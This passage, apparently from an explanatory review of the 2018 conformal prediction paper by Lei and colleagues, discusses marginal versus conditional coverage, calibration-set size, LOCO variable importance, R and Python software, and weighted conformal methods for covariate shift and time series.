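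Useful guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. If the groups do not overlap, the analyst can calibrate separately in each, as Vovk proposed. Each group then needs at least 9 calibration cases of its own at the 90% level. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a half-width for every sufficiently large group and use the largest half-width among the groups that contain the new case.

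How well this works depends on the variety of groups, measured by their VC dimension, which is the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. When the VC dimension is far below δn/(log n)², the method's intervals are close to the best of their kind. If each group is a ball, meaning the set of cases within some distance of a centre, then the collection of all balls in a space of d features has VC dimension d + 1. For balls in a space of at least 2n + 1 features, the 99.5% approach is essentially the best available among procedures that guarantee such coverage for all exchangeable data.

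*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still describes the limits on conditional coverage as fundamental. Researchers have therefore sought a weaker form of conditional coverage or added assumptions, for example that the conformity scores follow a mixture distribution.

With assumptions, conditional coverage can become approximately correct in large samples. Lei and colleagues define asymptotic conditional coverage using sets Λₙ of feature values, which contain a new case's features with probability approaching one. As printed, their definition requires that

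inf |P(Y ∈ Cₙ(x) | X = x) − (1 − α)| over x in Λₙ

approaches zero. The infimum is the smallest error in the set, so this condition can hold when coverage is correct at a single feature value. A band that covers 100% of responses on the left and 70% on the right would qualify if its coverage passed through 90% in between. To carry the intended meaning, the definition needs a supremum, the largest error in the set. The argument for Theorems 8 and 9 supports that version, because the conformal band approaches the true-function band, which has the right coverage at every x.

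Lei and colleagues accept in their conclusion that conditional coverage can be above 1 − α at some feature values and below it at others. They argue that this is not a disadvantage, because an accurate estimator gives a near-optimal band and a bad one still gives valid marginal coverage. This argument holds when the noise has the same distribution at every feature value, as Theorems 8 and 9 assume.

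A constant-width band does not have the same coverage at every x when the spread of the noise varies. In the article's sine-curve example, the noise grows in proportion to x. Suppose the analyst knew the true curve exactly and used a constant-width band with 90% coverage overall. By direct calculation, the band would cover nearly all responses at the left edge, 95% in the middle and only 67% at the right edge. A better estimate of the curve cannot help, because the analyst already knows it exactly. Locally weighted intervals greatly reduce the problem here by estimating the spread, but they do not guarantee coverage at each x either.

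No other distribution-free method could avoid the limitation to marginal coverage. But users can easily mistake marginal coverage for a stronger guarantee, and Tibshirani, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, stresses the difference in the slides *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction* (2022): "Repeat: not conditional!"

### The data set in hand

An analyst usually uses one data set for many predictions, but the marginal guarantee controls only the average coverage over all the data sets that could have arisen. Bian and Barber (2022) point out in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that 90% marginal coverage is possible even if one data set in ten gives intervals that never contain the response, as long as the other nine give intervals that always do.

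Split conformal prediction avoids this outcome when the calibration set is large. Hold the fitted model fixed, and let F(r) be the probability that a new residual is at most r. The coverage of the interval is then F(d), where d is the k-th smallest of the m calibration residuals. If the residuals have a continuous distribution, applying F to them gives m independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these draws, so it follows a Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(m + 1), in agreement with the rank argument, and its variance is

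k(m + 1 − k) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)).

Neither the model nor the distribution of the data affects this result. For α = 0.1, it gives the following values.

| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.5% | 6.3 | 17.6% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 | under 0.01% |

With 20 calibration cases, about 39% of data sets give coverage below 90%, even though average coverage is above 90%. In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques (2023) uses the Beta distribution to calculate how many calibration cases an analyst needs. A 95% chance that coverage is within 5 percentage points of 90% requires 128 cases, and the same chance that it is within 1 point requires 3,448.

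Vovk gives a simpler bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data sets, the miss rate is at most

α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.05, this limits the miss rate to 13.9%. The exact distribution gives about 11.6%.

An analyst who wants 95% confidence that their own intervals cover at least 90% of new responses can use a larger calibration residual as the half-width. This requires at least 29 calibration cases, compared with 9 for the marginal guarantee. Even the largest of m residuals gives less than 90% coverage if all m lie below the true 90% quantile, which happens with probability 0.9ᵐ, or 5.2% for 28 cases and 4.7% for 29.

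Full conformal prediction has no comparable guarantee. Bian and Barber prove that, for any distribution with continuous features, some fitting method that ignores the order of the data gives a miss rate of at least 1 − 1/n² with probability at least

α − 6√(log n / n).

In very large samples, a share of data sets close to α can therefore give intervals that almost never contain the response. At α = 0.1, the lower bound on this share is above zero only with more than about 38,000 cases, and the proof uses a fitting method built for the purpose. The same result holds for the jackknife+. CV+ does better when each of its K parts is large. With probability at least 1 − δ, its miss rate is at most 2α + √(2K ln(K/δ)/n). For methods without such a guarantee, *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) obtains one by assuming that the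 fitting method is stable.

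## How has the paper been received and used?

Later authors often cite the paper for split conformal prediction, a method that dates from 2002. They also cite it for its upper bound on coverage, which was new. There is a separate literature on LOCO, the paper's measure of variable importance.

### Credit for split conformal prediction

Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vladimir Vovk and Alexander Gammerman published split conformal prediction in 2002, in a conference paper on "inductive confidence machines". Angelopoulos and colleagues credit that paper with the first description of the method and with its standard score, the absolute residual. They also credit it with the locally weighted residual, for which Romano and colleagues cite later papers from 2008 and 2011.

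Lei and colleagues cite the 2002 paper and say they adapted their algorithm from a 2015 article by Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman. They say split conformal prediction "seems to have been overlooked". This seems fair for high-dimensional regression, where the method avoids the drawbacks of two others. Mohamed Hebiri's 2010 approximation sped up conformal prediction for the lasso but lost the coverage guarantee. A jackknife method that Lukas Steinberger and Hannes Leeb analysed in 2016 was valid only in large samples and under strong conditions.

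Later texts divide the credit differently. The tutorial slides *Distribution-Free Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (Dieuleveut and Zaffran, 2024) cite the 2002 paper, the 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, and the 2018 article for the method. They cite only the book and the article for the proof of the method's guarantees. The survey *Conformal Prediction Tools in R* (Diaz-Martinez, Wang and Moraga, 2026) credits Lei and colleagues with the upper bound.

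Angelopoulos and colleagues call the article seminal in their textbook and follow its notation. Dieuleveut and Zaffran label it the "pedagogical paper" on a chart of citations to the 2005 book. They also mark the paper on conformalized quantile regression, as the "boost paper", and a keynote talk by Emmanuel Candès at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The chart shows when interest grew, but it can't separate the article's effect from those of the other paper and the talk.

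### LOCO: measuring the importance of a variable

The article's second goal was to measure how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions, without assuming that the model is correct. LOCO, short for leave-one-covariate-out, does this by refitting the model without feature j and comparing the errors of the two fits. The excess error for a case (X, Y) is

Δⱼ = |Y − µ̂₍₋ⱼ₎(X)| − |Y − µ̂(X)|,

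where µ̂₍₋ⱼ₎ is the model fitted without feature j. A positive value means that leaving out the feature made the prediction for this case worse.

The local version of LOCO gives a range for the excess error of a single new case. The response is unknown, so the analyst computes the excess error for every y in a conformal interval C(x) of likely values. Suppose the full model predicts 10, the model without the feature predicts 13, and C(x) runs from 8 to 12. The excess error is 3 for any response between 8 and 10, then falls steadily to −1 at 12, so the range is −1 to 3.

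Whenever C(x) contains the true response, the range for each feature contains that feature's true excess error. The ranges are therefore all correct at the same time with probability at least 1 − α, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for the number of features.

These ranges can rarely show that a feature matters for a particular case. If C(x) is centred on the full model's prediction, the range lies entirely above zero only when dropping the feature moves the prediction by more than the width of C(x). In the example, dropping the feature moves the prediction by 3, but C(x) is 4 wide, so the range does not lie entirely above zero.

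This casts doubt on the noise level printed for the article's demonstration, a standard deviation of 1. The demonstration has 1,000 cases and six features, three of which affect the response through sine curves of height 1. Lei and colleagues report that many of the ranges for those three features lie above zero. With the printed noise, a 90% interval would be about 3.3 wide, while dropping a feature would move the prediction by about 1 at most. The simulated noise was presumably much smaller.

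The global version of LOCO tests whether a feature matters across all cases. The analyst fits both models on one half of the data, computes the excess errors on the other half, and tests whether their mean or median is above zero. For the mean, the 1 − α confidence interval is

θ̂ⱼ ± z_{α/2} sⱼ / √(n/2),

where θ̂ⱼ and sⱼ are the average and standard deviation of the n/2 excess errors and z_{α/2} is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. This interval is approximate and requires the errors to have finite variance. For the median, the sign test is valid at any sample size. If the median is zero or less, each excess error is positive with probability at most one half, so the analyst only has to count the positive ones. To test several features at once, Lei and colleagues divide α by their number.

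Lei and colleagues illustrated the global version with 200 cases and 500 independent features, only five of which affect the response. A lasso fitted to half of the cases selected all five relevant features and 12 irrelevant ones. They then refitted the lasso 17 times, leaving out one selected feature each time, and used the other 100 cases to compute a confidence interval for each median excess error. Each interval had level 1 − 0.1/17, about 99.4%, so that all 17 would be correct at once with probability at least 90%. The intervals for the five relevant features were well above zero, and the other 12 were close to zero. To pass a one-sided sign test at the same corrected level, a feature would need a positive excess error in at least 64 of the 100 cases.

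Lei and colleagues computed these intervals with a Wilcoxon test, which also assumes that the excess errors are distributed symmetrically. They may not be. In the example with predictions of 10 and 13, every response below 10 gives the same excess error of 3. The sign test does not assume symmetry.

Alessandro Rinaldo, Larry Wasserman and Max G'Sell developed the global version in *Bootstrapping and sample splitting for high-dimensional, assumption-lean inference* (2019). They proved bounds on the accuracy of normal and bootstrap confidence intervals after a data split, and found that LOCO measures can be estimated more accurately than regression coefficients when there are many features. If the fitted model gives a feature no weight, removing it may change nothing, so every excess error is zero and the usual test breaks down because there is no variance. They add a little random noise to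 the excess errors to prevent this. They also note that splitting makes inference more reliable but leaves the model fewer cases to learn from, so it may predict less well.

The main criticism of LOCO is that it understates the importance of correlated features. Suppose the response is X₁ + X₂ plus noise of standard deviation 1, and the two features are standard normal with correlation 0.99. Without X₁, the best model uses X₂ in its place, and the root-mean-square error rises only from 1 to 1.01. The same happens without X₂, but dropping both raises the error to 2.23. LOCO would therefore assign almost no importance to each feature, although together they explain most of the variation in the response. The paper's example could not reveal this problem because its 500 features were independent.

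One reply is that LOCO correctly measures how much a feature adds to prediction. If X₂ is already available, measuring X₁ adds little, which is useful to know when measurements are expensive. The low score is misleading only if an analyst takes it as evidence that X₁ has no effect on the response. Dropping correlated features as a group avoids part of the problem.

Isabella Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed another remedy in *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2024). They redefine a feature's importance as what it would be if the feature were independent of the others. In the example, X₁ would then count fully. But this measure is harder to estimate because it depends on combinations of features that rarely occur in the data, such as a high X₁ with a low X₂. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore add assumptions about the form of the regression function.

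### Software

Lei and colleagues released their methods as an R package, conformalInference, which users install from GitHub because it is not on CRAN, R's main package archive. The repository's lei2018 folder has code to reproduce all the examples in the article. Tibshirani, who maintains the project, later added a similar folder for a 2019 paper on covariate shift.

In 2022 Diquigiovanni, Fontana and colleagues released two related packages on CRAN. *conformalInference.multi* predicts several responses at once, and *conformalInference.fd* predicts whole curves. According to the Ecosyste.ms page *conformal*, which tracks the repository, each had fewer than 300 downloads in the month before late August 2025. The repository had last changed in August 2024, and nobody had opened an issue or proposed a code change in the previous year. The *conformalInference* entry in the MaRDI portal, a database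 of mathematical research, lists 34 publications that cite the original package, including the 2018 article itself.

Analysts now have several alternatives, most of which Diaz-Martinez and colleagues cover in their survey.

| Package | Language | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| pintervals | R | Predictions from any model, and the calibration responses |
| marginaleffects | R | A fitted model, with training and calibration data |
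| probably | R | A model fitted in the tidymodels framework |
| conformalForecast | R | A time series and a forecasting function |
| MAPIE, crepes | Python | A model, usually from the scikit-learn library |
| torchCP | Python | A model built in PyTorch |

The pintervals package needs nothing from a model except its predictions, because it uses split conformal prediction. Other packages exploit the structure of one kind of model, as the Python package *coverforest* (2025) does with random forests. Each tree in a random forest usually trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the cases, so the trees that did not use a case can predict its outcome out of sample without refitting. The package uses these predictions for a variant of the jackknife+, and its training and prediction can be two to nine times as fast as an existing implementation.

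Users who write their own code need to check the "+ 1" in the formulas. As printed, the survey's p-value formula for split conformal prediction includes the new case in the denominator but not in the numerator. This lowers coverage by as much as leaving out the "+ 1" did in the earlier example with 20 calibration cases. The survey's formula for the interval's half-width is correct.

### Two uses of the upper bound

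Diaz-Martinez and colleagues demonstrate the R packages on 39,692 records from a wind turbine in Turkey. They predict the turbine's power output from the wind speed with three models, including a random forest, and build 95% intervals from absolute residuals. They use the upper bound to decide how many cases to hold back for calibration. With m calibration cases, average coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(m + 1). To keep this below a chosen limit ν, they need

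m ≥ 1/(ν + α − 1) − 1.

The survey gives ν as 0.95001, which would require 99,999 calibration cases, more than twice the size of the data set. But the calibration set had about 10,000 cases, which corresponds to ν = 0.9501, so the printed value probably has one zero too many.

This rule is a poor way to choose m. With 10,000 cases, the upper bound exceeds 95% by only 0.01 percentage points, but coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. The Beta distribution of coverage is therefore a better basis for the choice. Diaz-Martinez and colleagues themselves warn that the rule does not predict the coverage an analyst will observe.

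*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses both coverage bounds, which it attributes to Lei and colleagues and to Vovk and colleagues, to derive an upper limit on how uncertain a response remains once the features are known. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the response.

Suppose there are ten possible labels, every prediction set contains two of them, and 90% of the sets contain the true label. Finding out whether the true label is in the set takes 0.47 bits on average. Identifying it then takes at most 1 bit if it is in the set and 3 bits if it is one of the eight outside. The total is at most 0.47 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.67 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for ten equally likely labels. Because the miss rate enters this calculation in several places, the argument requires a guarantee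 that the rate is neither much above nor much below α.

### When new cases come from a different distribution

The wind-turbine example randomly divides its records into training, calibration and test sets. This makes the calibration and test records exchangeable, so the guarantee applies to the test set. It would not apply to the following year's records if the weather changed or the turbine wore out, because the new residuals might tend to be larger.

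Coverage can fall even if the relation between features and response stays the same. Suppose 80% of past patients were young and 20% were old, and a constant-width interval covers 95% of responses among the young and 70% among the old. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If a new hospital has 20% young and 80% old patients, coverage there is 75%.

Statisticians call this change covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the response at each feature value does not. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Aaditya Ramdas showed how to correct for it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Their method uses the ratio w(x), which is the frequency of the feature value x among new cases divided by its frequency among past ones. In the example, w is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for young patients and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for old ones.

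In the split version, the analyst fits the model and computes the calibration residuals as usual. For a new case with features x, calibration case i then receives the weight

w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₘ) + w(x)),

where X₁, …, Xₘ are the features of the calibration cases. The new case receives w(x) divided by the same total, and the method treats its unknown residual as infinite. The half-width of the interval is the smallest value d for which the residuals no larger than d have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary split conformal interval.

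The proof adapts the rank argument. If we see all m + 1 cases without knowing which is new, and the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, a case's probability of being the new one is proportional to w, so an old patient is 16 times as likely as a young one to be the new case. The new residual therefore behaves like a random draw from the m + 1 residuals with these weights, and it is at most d with probability at least 1 − α.

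With 80 young and 20 old calibration patients, the ratios sum to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 100. A new patient who is old adds 4, so the calibration patients whose residuals fall within the half-width must have ratios that sum to at least 90% of 104, or 93.6. Those outside can account for at most 6.4 of the original 100, so at most one of them can be old. The interval must be wide enough for at least 19 of the 20 old patients, whereas the constant-width interval covered only 70% of them.

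The correction reduces the effective sample size because a few cases now have most of the weight. These 100 calibration patients are equivalent to only about 31 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. If the new case's own weight exceeds α, the interval is infinite.

The exact guarantee also requires the analyst to know w up to a constant factor. Analysts can estimate w by training a classifier to distinguish the features of new cases from those of past ones, since the classifier's odds are proportional to w. Coverage then depends on how accurate this estimate is. In an experiment on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, Tibshirani and his co-authors found that ordinary conformal intervals fell well short of 90% coverage under a shift, while weighted intervals came close to it, even with estimated weights. Newer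 software, such as Coverdale's 2026 R package *predictset*, includes the method.

Weighting by features cannot help when the relation between features and response changes. If all house prices rise by 20%, a model trained on the old prices will predict too low a price for houses of every size and location, but the weight w will still equal 1 everywhere. Weighting also cannot help when new cases have features that never occurred in the past.

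Both problems are common in time series. Diaz-Martinez and colleagues note that standard conformal methods can systematically cover too few responses in that setting. They describe a 2023 method by Barber and colleagues that gives more weight to the past cases an analyst trusts most, such as recent ones. It keeps exact coverage if the data are exchangeable and gives approximate coverage otherwise.

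Isaac Gibbs and Candès took a different approach in 2021, adjusting the miscoverage level after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the interval at time t missed the response and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore balances nine hits, and the long-run share of misses approaches 10% however the data change. This guarantee concerns the average over a long period, so the misses can still cluster just after a sudden change.
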